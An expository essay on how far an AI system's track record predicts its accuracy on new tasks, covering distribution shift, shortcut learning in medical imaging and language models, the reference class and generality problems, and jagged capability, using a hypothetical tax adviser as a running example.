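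Researchers disagree about how common harmful shortcuts are outside benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks that show the line contain no shift in which relying on a shortcut would reduce accuracy. If they are right, the line is poor evidence that shortcuts are harmless, though it is still good evidence about shifts like those in the benchmarks, several of which came from real changes of place or time.

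*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these comparisons of methods that estimate accuracy without correct answers. It tested ten methods on 1,444 models and 29 new datasets. A method passed on a dataset if its ranking of the models had a correlation above 0.7 with their ranking by actual accuracy. Nine of the ten passed on CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial damage such as fog, the kind of data their developers had most often used to test them. None passed on either of two wildlife datasets.

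The methods did worst where shortcuts were strong. In one dataset of faces, most blond people in the training data were women, and the test consisted of blond men. Models confidently classified the men as not blond, and no method met the 0.7 threshold. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.996 on ImageNet-V2 but −0.637 on Camelyon17, where it tended to rank worse models above better ones. The threshold is also lenient for the partner's purposes, because a method can rank models perfectly and still overestimate the accuracy of every one.

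### Language models

Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested the agreement method on language models, mostly small ones such as GPT-2. They took a model already trained on a large body of text and gave many copies of it a little further training on a particular task. When the copies differed only in the order or selection of their training examples, they agreed almost as often on new data as on old, and the method predicted too small a loss of accuracy. It worked much better when each copy started with different random values in its final layer. For models trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and then tested on Reddit posts, the predictions were off by an average of 3.5% of the true score with random final layers and 9.6% with reordered training data. The method also worked on language tasks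 when it compared models from different developers.

More recent evidence gives some reason to doubt that today's models differ enough from one another. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compares the answers of 32 language models with human labels on three tests of reasoning about sentences. On 38 questions in one test, all 32 models disagreed with the human label. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such questions would have been far below one. Some of these questions may simply be hard, but whatever the cause, unanimity on them did not indicate that the models were right.

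*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that made rough estimates of quantities. The errors of different models correlated at 0.59. At that level, 30 estimates from different models carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. The results are a reason for caution about the agreement method, but they don't refute it. Neither experiment tested the method, and it doesn't need independent errors, only that agreement and accuracy fall together.

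In the 32-model comparison, the models' rankings changed from test to test. Grok 4.6 agreed least with the human labels on one of the three tests and most on another. This is compatible with Miller and colleagues' result, because they changed the data but kept the task the same, whereas these three tests used different tasks. It is unclear which result is the better guide to a move from wages to partnerships.

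Rewording questions can lower a language model's score. *SPENCE* (2026) tested models that turn English questions into database queries, using rewordings that were progressively less like the original questions. On three older benchmarks, accuracy fell as the wording became less similar. On a newer one, BIRD, it fell little or not at all. The researchers suspect that the models had seen the older questions in training, in which case part of the original score came from memory.

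*Operadic consistency* (2026) presents a method that predicts a language model's accuracy quite well from how consistent its own answers are on questions that need several steps of reasoning. The researchers fitted the relation between consistency and accuracy on eleven models and used it to predict the accuracy of a twelfth. Across four datasets, the average error was 3.0 percentage points, and the largest was 13.1.

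But this method predicts how a new model will do on familiar questions, and the partner needs to know how a familiar model will do on new ones. To use it, somebody would first have to mark eleven other advisers' answers about partnerships, and anyone who could do that could mark a sample of her adviser's answers instead. If a specialist marked 100 of them, chosen at random, and found 85 correct, the 95% interval for the adviser's accuracy on partnership questions would run from about 78% to 92%. That is less precise than the agreement method at its best, but direct marking would count an error even if every other adviser had made the same one.

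## How can a system be accurate for the wrong reasons?

A classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs by the background is an example of what researchers call shortcut learning. Shortcuts are a particular problem for anyone who relies on track records, because they can raise a system's score on the checked cases, so the system with the better record can be the one that does worse elsewhere.

### A hint that beats the true sign

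Suppose the tax adviser answers yes-or-no questions about whether a benefit from an employer is taxable, and half of the benefits are. Suppose also that checking whether the employee could exchange the benefit for cash gives the right answer 90% of the time at any firm. At the first firm, a payroll clerk reads each question before the adviser does and attaches a withholding form if she thinks the benefit is taxable. She is right 95% of the time. At a second firm, software attaches the form to every question. An adviser that relies on the form will be right 95% of the time at the first firm, but at the second it will always say yes and be right only half the time.

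Accountants at the first firm compare two advisers on 2,000 questions. The one that relies on the form gets about 1,900 right, and the one that relies on cash value gets about 1,800. A gap that large is very unlikely to be luck, and a bigger test would only make the accountants more confident in their choice. Yet at the second firm, the adviser they chose is right 50% of the time, while the one they rejected is right 90%.

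An adviser that uses both signs does no better. The form is the stronger evidence at the first firm, so the most accurate policy there is to follow it whenever the two signs conflict, which gives the same answers as ignoring cash value. The adviser's stated confidence would also mislead people. If the signs err independently, it should learn to be 99% sure when they agree and 68% sure when they conflict. At the second firm, it would be right 90% of the time when they agree and 10% of the time when they conflict.

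The test results do contain a warning in the 100 or so questions, out of 2,000, that the clerk got wrong. The form-based adviser got all of those wrong too, while the other adviser got about 90 of them right. But the accountants wouldn't think to score those questions separately unless they already suspected the form.

### Why training finds the hint

A training algorithm adjusts a system to reduce its errors on the training examples. The algorithm doesn't specify which features the developers had in mind, so the system can use any feature that lowers the error. It tends to learn simple features first. Once one of them is enough to get most of the examples right, few errors remain to make the system learn anything harder. The developers then test the system on examples from the same source, which contain the same simple feature.

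*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changed, because it had learned to use position. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separated the training pictures, so nothing in the data marked shape as the intended rule, and more pictures with the same layout would not have helped.

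The problem is older than machine learning. Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, but the ability disappeared when researchers controlled for the smell of the paint.

Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, report what may be the same process in a much larger system. They compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes both images and text, with a version trained further on about 23,000 medical image questions, where only correct answers were rewarded. On 400 test questions with images, the further-trained version scored 58.8% and the original 56.5%, a difference that could be chance. Without the images, they scored 54.8% and 34.5%. The extra training seems mostly to have taught the model to answer without the image. Some of the gain may be because the further-trained version is more willing to answer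 when the image is missing, since the scores with a blank grey image were much closer, at 46.3% and 43.5%.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its AUC, the chance that a random scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.931 on new scans from the same two institutions but 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

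Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans and 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking the scans by hospital alone would have reached an AUC of 0.861 for detecting pneumonia. A network can easily learn to identify the hospital. When Zech and colleagues trained one to do so, it was right on more than 99.9% of the scans from each source.

They then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new scans from the original hospitals. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score rose on scans from the original hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

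Some networks' track records in the study did carry over to a new site. A network trained only on NIH scans scored 0.750 at NIH and 0.725 in Indiana, and one trained only on Mount Sinai scans scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.756 in Indiana. Neither drop was statistically significant, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the comparison could easily have missed a real drop.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that systems for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on features other than signs of disease. The systems appeared accurate but failed in new hospitals.

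### Equal scores, different models

In the tax example, the form was the better guide at the first firm, so any competent training run would have favoured it. A different problem arises when several rules score equally well and the system learns one of them by chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on test data from the training distribution.

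An epidemic forecast can match early case counts for the wrong reasons. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the daily rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. A forecast that assumes β is 0.3 and D is 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does one that assumes β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both forecasts fit the early case counts equally well, but under the standard equations, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%. A doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious can tell which forecast is right.

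D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. On brightened photographs, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the seed affects accuracy much more for some changes than for others.

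This is compatible with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found between old and new accuracy. Their models had widely different scores on the old data, while these 50 copies had nearly the same score, so a line based on old scores cannot predict how the copies will differ on new data.

The seed can also affect how heavily a model relies on a shortcut. In another experiment, 100 versions of the language model BERT were about equally good at judging how similar two sentences were. D'Amour and colleagues then measured how strongly each version associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

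### Medical image questions without the image

Much of the recent evidence comes from multiple-choice questions about medical images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on a chest X-ray benchmark with the X-rays removed. On questions it had not seen, the model beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since a model can score this well without the X-rays, a similar score from a system that does receive them isn't enough to show that it can read them.

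*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited 7,706 questions from six medical datasets for the cues that make this possible, giving models different parts of each question. The researchers also built a subset of 1,000 questions, also called MedQA-MM, from which they had tried to remove the cues. The first column of figures is an average over 13 versions of openly available models.

| What the model received | Accuracy, six datasets | Accuracy, MedQA-MM |
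|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% | 26.59% |
| Question and options | 53.96% | 5.21% |
| Image and options | 43.84% | 28.47% |
| Options only | 29.71% | 12.33% |

On the six datasets, adding the image raised the models' accuracy by less than nine percentage points over the text alone. Some of the text, such as the patient's history, is legitimate evidence, but some is not. In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 edit the options to remove this difference without changing the medical content or the correct answer, and average accuracy fell by 6.58 points. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. This suggests that the edits drew the models towards particular options and did not just make the questions harder.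 Removing absolute words such as "always" and "never" from wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.50 points, and removing telltale phrases about location or direction lowered it by 4.77.

The text-only score of 5.21% on MedQA-MM is well below the roughly 20% expected from guessing, so the absence of cues alone can't explain it. The score is probably so low because the builders favoured questions that seemed to depend on the image, which may have left many whose text points to a wrong answer. The 26.59% score doesn't measure the models' true ability to read medical images either, because the builders also selected for difficulty, and in a sample of 70 errors they traced 29 mainly to faults in the question or the data.

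*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest of that year. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*, another medical journal. The researchers then chose 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 answered 66.3% of these correctly with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

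The wrong options seem to have helped GPT-5 guess. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four with options from unrelated questions, its accuracy without the image fell to 20%. With the image, its accuracy rose to 90.9%, as one would expect if the model could tell that the new options did not fit. Shuffling the options lowered accuracy without the image by 5.7 points, but that is only ten questions out of 175.

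In another test, Gu and colleagues swapped the images in 40 questions for ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they read as evidence of shortcuts. The same figures also show that the model was using the images. A system that ignored them would give the same answer both times and be right at most once, so its two scores could not add up to more than 100%, but GPT-5's add up to 135%.

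How much a model relies on images can also depend on the subject. Zafar and colleagues replaced images with similar-looking ones that had a different correct answer. Four small models then scored 48 to 61 points lower on general benchmarks, but at most 6.5 points lower on medical ones. A good record with everyday photographs would therefore have been poor evidence that the same models were using the medical images.

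### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Language models can also pick up hints from the form of a sentence. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, trained three sizes of the open language model OLMo-2 on 21,606 statements that linked pairs of names, such as Paris and France. Each subject, such as countries or artistic genres, had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech.

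The researchers then put pairs of names from one subject into the sentence pattern of another. The largest model's accuracy fell from 94% to 40%, although the sentences still expressed a link between the same two names. When they kept the pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. One model even answered "France" to the random words "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" But random words usually stopped the trained models from giving the original answer, and the largest gave it only 13% of the time.

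The evidence about models already in use is weaker. Shaib and colleagues asked models to classify tweets as positive or negative, and replaced words in the instructions with synonyms. GPT-4o scored 69% with patterns classed as familiar and 36% with the others. OLMo-2 7B scored 85% and 48%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both. But the researchers classed a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, so the gaps could also appear if a model found some wordings harder for another reason and did worse on close variants of them. They acknowledge that they could not confirm whether GPT-4o had been trained on the data in question, and they did not test reasoning models.

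### Is a shortcut harmful where it still works?

One could reply that a shortcut does no harm as long as it works. If every future question comes from the first firm, the adviser that goes by the form is better. If a share q of the questions comes from the second firm, that adviser's accuracy is 95 − 45q percent, which stays above the other adviser's 90% as long as q is less than one in nine.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the system is for. Wang and colleagues point out that a chest tube in an X-ray may be what one question asks about but give away the answer to another. A doctor who reaches the right diagnosis from a patient's history has done nothing wrong, but a hospital that buys a system to read scans wants it to add something to that history.

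The reply also assumes that the score describes how well the system works for each user, which can be false even in the original setting. The pneumonia network's AUC of 0.931 came from ranking scans from both sources together. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. A Mount Sinai doctor's patients are all at the same hospital, so knowing the hospital does not help distinguish between them, and the combined figure overstates what the network can do for that doctor.

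Sometimes using the system removes the hint. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. If doctors consulted the classifier before making up their own minds, there would be no ink. Similarly, the first firm might decide that such an accurate adviser makes the payroll clerk unnecessary, and then nobody would attach the forms.

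A shortcut can also hide a fault. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models about images without attaching them. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. If a scan fails to upload, a doctor may get a plausible report with no sign that anything is wrong.

### Tests that expose a shortcut

The simplest test is to remove the input that the system is supposed to use. If the score barely falls, the questions can be answered without that input, though the system may still use it when it is there. A large fall can also mislead. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, replaced the images in 60 Italian exam questions with blanks. GPT-4o lost 27.9 points, largely because it refused to answer, while three other models lost between 2.4 and 8.5 points.

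Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 generally did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Benchmark builders often look for questions that don't need an image by telling the model to guess without one, so they will probably miss some.

A more precise test changes only the suspected hint, as Wang and colleagues did with the length of the options. This can show that the hint affects the answers, but it works only for hints somebody has thought of, and the edit may accidentally make the question harder.

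Testing a system in a new place doesn't require anyone to guess the hint, but the new place may share it. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that testing on outside data is not enough to show that a system relies on signs of disease. Developers can also retrain a model with different random seeds and compare the copies, but a vendor's customers cannot. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can sometimes detect the problem directly. In *Mirage Probes* (2026), simple classifiers that read the internal activity of two open models could pick out answers that were not based on the image.

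The partner can see only the adviser's answers, but she can still run a small test by rewording her question, changing the firm's name or reordering the facts, none of which should affect the conclusion. If the conclusion changes, she has a good reason not to rely on the adviser. If it stays the same, she has learned only that it does not depend on the details she changed.

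## Which past tasks count as similar to the new one?

Suppose an employee who was paid partly in shares of a foreign company asks the tax adviser how a rule that took effect this year applies to him. The accountants have labelled each of their 2,000 checked questions as routine or unusual, and as about this year's law or older law. The employee's question is unusual and about this year's law. How likely is the adviser to answer it correctly?

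Statisticians estimate the chance of success in a new case from the success rate in a group of past cases, which they call a reference class. The employee's question belongs to several:

| Reference class | Checked | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% | 94–96% |
| This year's law | 500 | 485 | 97% | 95–98% |
| Unusual | 400 | 316 | 79% | 75–83% |
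| Unusual and about this year's law | 10 | 6 | 60% | 26–88% |

The largest class gives the most precise figure, but 1,600 of its questions were routine, and the adviser got 99% of those right. The smallest class is the most like his question, but ten cases are too few for a useful estimate. If the accountants also matched his income, state and foreign shares, they would probably have no cases left.

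Ten cases are still enough for the employee to rule out the 97% figure, but not the 79% one. If the adviser were 97% accurate on such questions, the chance of it getting six or fewer out of ten right would be about 1 in 7,000. At 79% accuracy, the chance would be about 1 in 7.

The 97% was misleading because 490 of the 500 questions about this year's law were routine. On routine questions, the adviser got 97.8% right for this year's law and 99.5% for older law. On unusual ones, it got 60% right for this year's law and 79.5% for older law. It did worse on this year's law in both groups, but its overall score was higher (97%, compared with 94.3% on older law) because a smaller share of those questions were unusual. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

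Someone who fits a statistical model to all 2,000 cases, instead of choosing a class, still has to assume something about how unusual questions resemble routine ones. On routine questions, the new law lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, which multiplied the odds of an error by about five. If it also lowers accuracy on unusual questions by 1.8 points, the employee's chance of a right answer is about 78%. If it instead multiplies the odds of an error on those questions by about five, his chance is about 43%. The ten cases are compatible with both figures.

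### From Venn to Hájek

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) traces this problem to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. Venn, a Victorian logician, imagined that nine out of ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from it. Both statistics can be true, so an Englishman with consumption would have one reason to go and one reason to stay away.

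Reichenbach, who named the problem, recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. He thought that when two classes overlap and nobody has data on the overlap, no formal rule could settle the matter and the only remedy was to collect that data. This is good advice for the employee's firm. The accountants could ask the adviser another 90 unusual questions about this year's law and mark the answers, if they can.

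The reference class problem is most obvious for frequentists, who define probability as a share of cases in some class. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of all the other main interpretations face it too, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. A theory that lets people believe whatever they like avoids the problem but doesn't explain why probability should guide decisions, while a theory that requires beliefs to fit the evidence has to specify which evidence. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) similarly argues that in medicine, calling a patient's risk a degree of belief still leaves the doctor to decide which objective considerations should determine it.

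Hájek thought we could dissolve the question of what an event's probability really is by accepting that an event has a probability only relative to a description. He conceded that this leaves open which description a person should act on.

Hu shows that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group. She discusses risk scores, such as a defendant's estimated chance of reoffending. A score is calibrated within a group if, for example, about 70% of the group's members with a score of 70% do reoffend. Developers can check this for men and women, or for a few ethnic groups, but the cases that an imperfect predictor got wrong can always be put into a group of their own, where its scores aren't calibrated. Since each person belongs to many groups, calibration within one of them doesn't settle what the score means for that person.

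### The generality problem

Philosophers who study justified belief have met a version of this problem. According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, ask which process that is. In their example, Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that it is a maple. The events in her eyes and brain happened only once, so they have no success rate. Only a *type* of process has one, and these events belong to countless types. Smith formed a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She identified a tree by the shape of its leaves, which may be more reliable. Because the window is solid, she also identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people are generally bad at.

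Similarly, the employee who accepts the adviser's answer believes the adviser, believes it about this year's law, and believes it about an unusual case.

Conee and Feldman want a general rule for picking the relevant type that gives plausible verdicts without covertly relying on some other standard of good evidence. They argue that everyday categories are too broad, because a quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the yard but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has.

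Very narrow types fail as well. Suppose Jones thinks nine is the magic number for elms, so when he counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six and gets nine, he concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves with that many notches, the type "sees exactly this leaf and believes it is an elm" always produces a true belief, so Jones would be as justified as a botanist. Conee and Feldman also reject types taken from psychology, because one mental event falls under many psychological laws, and they call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

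Bishop (2010) argues in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* that some version of the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification. Conee (2013) replies in *The specificity of the generality problem* that reliabilism has a generality problem of its own. Either way, anyone who trusts the adviser because of its record needs an answer to the problem. So does anyone who defends computational reliabilism, the view that signs of reliability can justify belief in a computer's output even if the believer can't see how the computer works.

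### Measuring reliability close to the present case

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that an AI system's reliability should be measured over a smaller range of cases than reliabilists usually use. He notes that they usually count every case a process could handle. By that standard, almost no learned system is reliable. An image classifier will accept any grid of pixels, including pure static, and it can also get realistic pictures wrong. Buijsman cites an experiment in which a classifier misidentified vehicles in 97% of possible poses and took an overturned school bus for a snowplow. Yet people can surely learn something from a classifier that is nearly always right about upright vehicles.

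In his view, the training data can't set that range because it may leave out normal cases, such as a stop sign with tape on it. The designers' intentions can't set it either, because designers may hope for too much or too little. GPT-3, an early large language model, could for example do many tasks that its designers probably hadn't expected.

Buijsman instead restricts the range in two ways. The cases should have similar content, so if a vision system recognises teapots well and printers badly, its record justifies trusting it only about teapots. They should also have similar inputs. He cites software that judged people's gender from photographs and was about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate for the group it did worst on. On his view, a user can be justified in believing its output about a white man's face but not about an African-American woman's. He adds that the system's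 success within the range must not be due to luck.

"Similar inputs" can be made exact. One measure that Buijsman mentions adds up the differences between two inputs, feature by feature:

distance(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / m_k,

where x_k is the value of feature k and m_k is its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature usually varies. If m is $20,000 for income and 10 years for age, a difference of $20,000 counts as much as a difference of ten years.

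Someone still has to choose the features. If the accountants recorded only income and age, the "nearest" past questions might all come from people without foreign shares. If they added a yes-or-no feature for foreign shares and fewer than half the employees owned any, the median absolute deviation would be zero, and the formula would divide by zero. The accountants would then have to pick a weight themselves, as they would for any other feature that most past cases lack.

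The size of the range matters too. Someone who adds two positive whole numbers instead of multiplying them will get the right answer only for 2 × 2, so a range containing only that problem would make a wrong method look perfect. Buijsman therefore wants the range to be reasonably large, but not too large, and fixed without regard to where the system succeeds. Otherwise one could keep splitting the cases until every class contained only right answers or only wrong ones. His proposal gives the employee good reason to ignore the 95% figure for all questions, but no way to choose between the 400 unusual cases and the ten closest ones.

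### Who decides what is similar

Whoever records the data decides in advance much of what will count as similar. The employee can look up the adviser's accuracy on unusual questions only because the accountants labelled them. If the accountants labelled some questions "unusual" after seeing that the adviser had got them wrong, the 79% would be too low. A vendor has a reason to advertise the 95%. Even careful people tend to group questions that look alike to them, but those questions may not be alike for the model.

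Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, complain that machine learning researchers rarely discuss choices such as which features to use, although the features determine which people a system treats as similar. They also show that the choice of population matters. They trained pairs of models to predict incomes from US census data for the four largest states, one on data from 2017 and the other on data from 2014 to 2017. With well-tuned models, about 10% of the predictions for 2018 differed by at least 10%, yet average accuracy was almost the same. The choice of training years could therefore noticeably change the prediction for a person, even though overall accuracy gives little reason to prefer either option.

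### Grue

An example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman suggests that the record itself can't show which cases belong together. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before midnight tonight and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. These observations fit both the pattern "all emeralds are green", which predicts that an emerald first examined tomorrow will be green, and the pattern "all emeralds are grue", which predicts that it will be blue.

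The adviser's record has the same weakness. We can call an answer "rightish" if it is right and the accountants have checked that kind of question, or if it is wrong and they haven't. The adviser's 1,900 right answers were all rightish and its 100 wrong ones were not, so 95% of its answers have been rightish. If that continues, 95% of its answers about partnerships, which the accountants haven't checked, will be wrong.

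Goodman argued that whether "rightish" is an artificial word depends on which word one starts with. Its definition mentions what the accountants have checked, but someone who grew up with "rightish" would have to mention this too when defining "right", as rightish for checked kinds of question and not rightish for the others. Goodman preferred words that people had used successfully in earlier predictions. He later suspected, in a passage that Höltgen and Williamson quote, that "inductive practice may provide the basis for some canons of similarity", and not the other way round. This does not help much with a new kind of system, because people have little inductive practice with it.

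Norton's material theory gives a more useful answer. It holds that every good induction rests on facts about its subject. Emeralds get their colour from traces of chromium or vanadium, which are not affected by the date someone examines a stone. Similarly, if nothing in the adviser's software depends on which answers the accountants have read, there is no reason to expect its answers to stay rightish.

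Facts can also support a class that looks artificial. Suppose the adviser's training data ended last year and the vendor never gave it the new rules. Then "right about law that predates the training data" is a sensible pattern to project, even though it mentions a date, as "grue" does. Learning this would help the employee more than any of the four percentages. But the material theory gives no method for finding such facts, and he would depend on the vendor to tell him.

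### Does making many predictions help?

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, accept that data alone can't determine the right reference class for one person. They argue that the problem is smaller for someone who makes many predictions. If two forecasters often disagree by a large amount, at least one of them must be wrong on average over those cases, and the data can show which one.

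Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast the chance that the adviser will answer a question correctly. Ana groups questions by the age of the law, and forecasts 97% for this year's law and 94.3% for older law. Ben forecasts 99% for routine questions and 79% for unusual ones. Each forecast matches the adviser's average accuracy for that group. Ana and Ben differ by more than five percentage points only on the 400 unusual questions, where Ana's forecasts average 94.4%. The adviser got 79% of those right, so Ana lowers all her forecasts for unusual questions by 15.4 points. Her forecast for the employee's question falls from 97% to 81.6%, while Ben's remains 79%.

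The general argument works the same way. If one forecaster's predictions are higher than the other's by more than ε on every case in a class, at least one of the forecasters must be off by more than ε/2 on average in that class. Correcting that forecaster reduces its average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end. Roth and Tolbert estimate that it takes about 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 examples to bring two reasonably good forecasters within five points of each other on 95% of cases.

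This helps a firm that makes thousands of forecasts, but it doesn't do much for the employee. Ana and Ben now nearly agree about his question, although the adviser got only six of the ten closest cases right. Questions like his make up 0.5% of the total, and the method allows the forecasters to keep disagreeing about up to 5%. They could check questions like his separately, but ten cases are too few to work out how far to correct their forecasts.

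Höltgen and Williamson object to the proof's assumptions that forecasters can keep drawing cases from one fixed distribution, that the same cases can turn up again, and that the way of describing the cases is fixed. In practice, the people whose outcomes someone wants to predict are usually not in the old data, and some have profiles that never occurred before. Ana's corrected forecasts may therefore be wrong about next year if the unusual questions change, though her original forecasts were still wrong about the past.

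### The argument that there is no problem

*A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) holds that there is no problem to solve, because probabilities are always relative to a well-defined experiment. Drawing one of the 400 unusual questions at random is a different experiment from drawing one of the 500 about this year's law, so 79% and 97% do not conflict. This view is close to Hájek's answer about what probabilities are, and it likewise leaves the employee to choose between the two figures.

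Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which describes a situation by a few selected features and then turns the description into a number. In his view, there is no true probability that this number should match. A method is useful if it is calibrated, which he defines broadly to mean that its forecast probabilities over a given set of cases add up to the number of events that happen. Because different methods may be calibrated on different sets, he thinks people should choose one they expect to be calibrated on the sets they care about.

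So the same accuracy figure can be useful to the employer but not to the employee. If the mix of questions stays the same, a forecast of 95% accuracy lets the employer plan for about 100 errors in the next 2,000 answers, but the employee cares about only one answer.

However, similarity matters again when anyone applies a method to future cases. Höltgen assumes that a method that has repeatedly been calibrated on some sets will be calibrated on *similar* sets. He supports this with a proof that large samples are rarely unrepresentative of the population they come from. As with any test score, someone still has to judge whether the next case belongs to that population.

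Höltgen grants that we can't expect calibration when someone makes only a few high-stakes decisions. He thinks past calibration is still some reason to trust a single forecast, but that more caution may be sensible in such cases. If a mistake would be serious, the employee could reasonably plan as though the adviser's chance of being right were closer to 60% than 79%.

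## Do tasks that look alike to people look alike to AI models?

When the accountants labelled the adviser's questions "routine" or "unusual", they went by what seems routine to an accountant. That standard works well for judging people. If a new colleague correctly explains how two states tax a partner's credits, nobody checks whether she can add a column of figures.

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) points out that employers look for the skills that set candidates apart and take for granted the basic ones that nearly all adults share. People also learn many skills in a fixed order, such as addition before calculus, so someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add. In Norton's terms, facts about how people learn make this a good inference.

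A language model learns from a huge body of text, not from a sequence of school courses, so those facts don't apply to it. Its strengths and weaknesses may not match what people find easy or hard, a pattern known as jagged capability. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is unreliable.

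A small experiment in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* suggests one way that jagged skills arise. The researchers trained networks on a task whose answers depend on some simpler sums. The networks did almost perfectly on ordinary cases, but they had learned only an approximate version of the sums and failed on cases the researchers constructed as tests. The items they put in the wrong category tended to lie near a cut-off. Similarly, a tax adviser who only roughly knows how to total someone's income could be right about most employees and wrong about those near a threshold. The researchers think this explains only part of the networks' failures.

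### What people expect after seeing one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalize from one of a model's answers to another. Their "human generalization function", b(x | x′, f), is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, once the person has seen its answer to question x′.

In an online survey, Vafa and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 of these judgements. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and covered subjects such as law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

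For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the early responses and used it to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. On 492 further pairs, BERT predicted whether people would revise their estimates with an AUC of 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5, so people's generalizations are fairly predictable. GPT-4, which saw only ten examples, reached 0.64.

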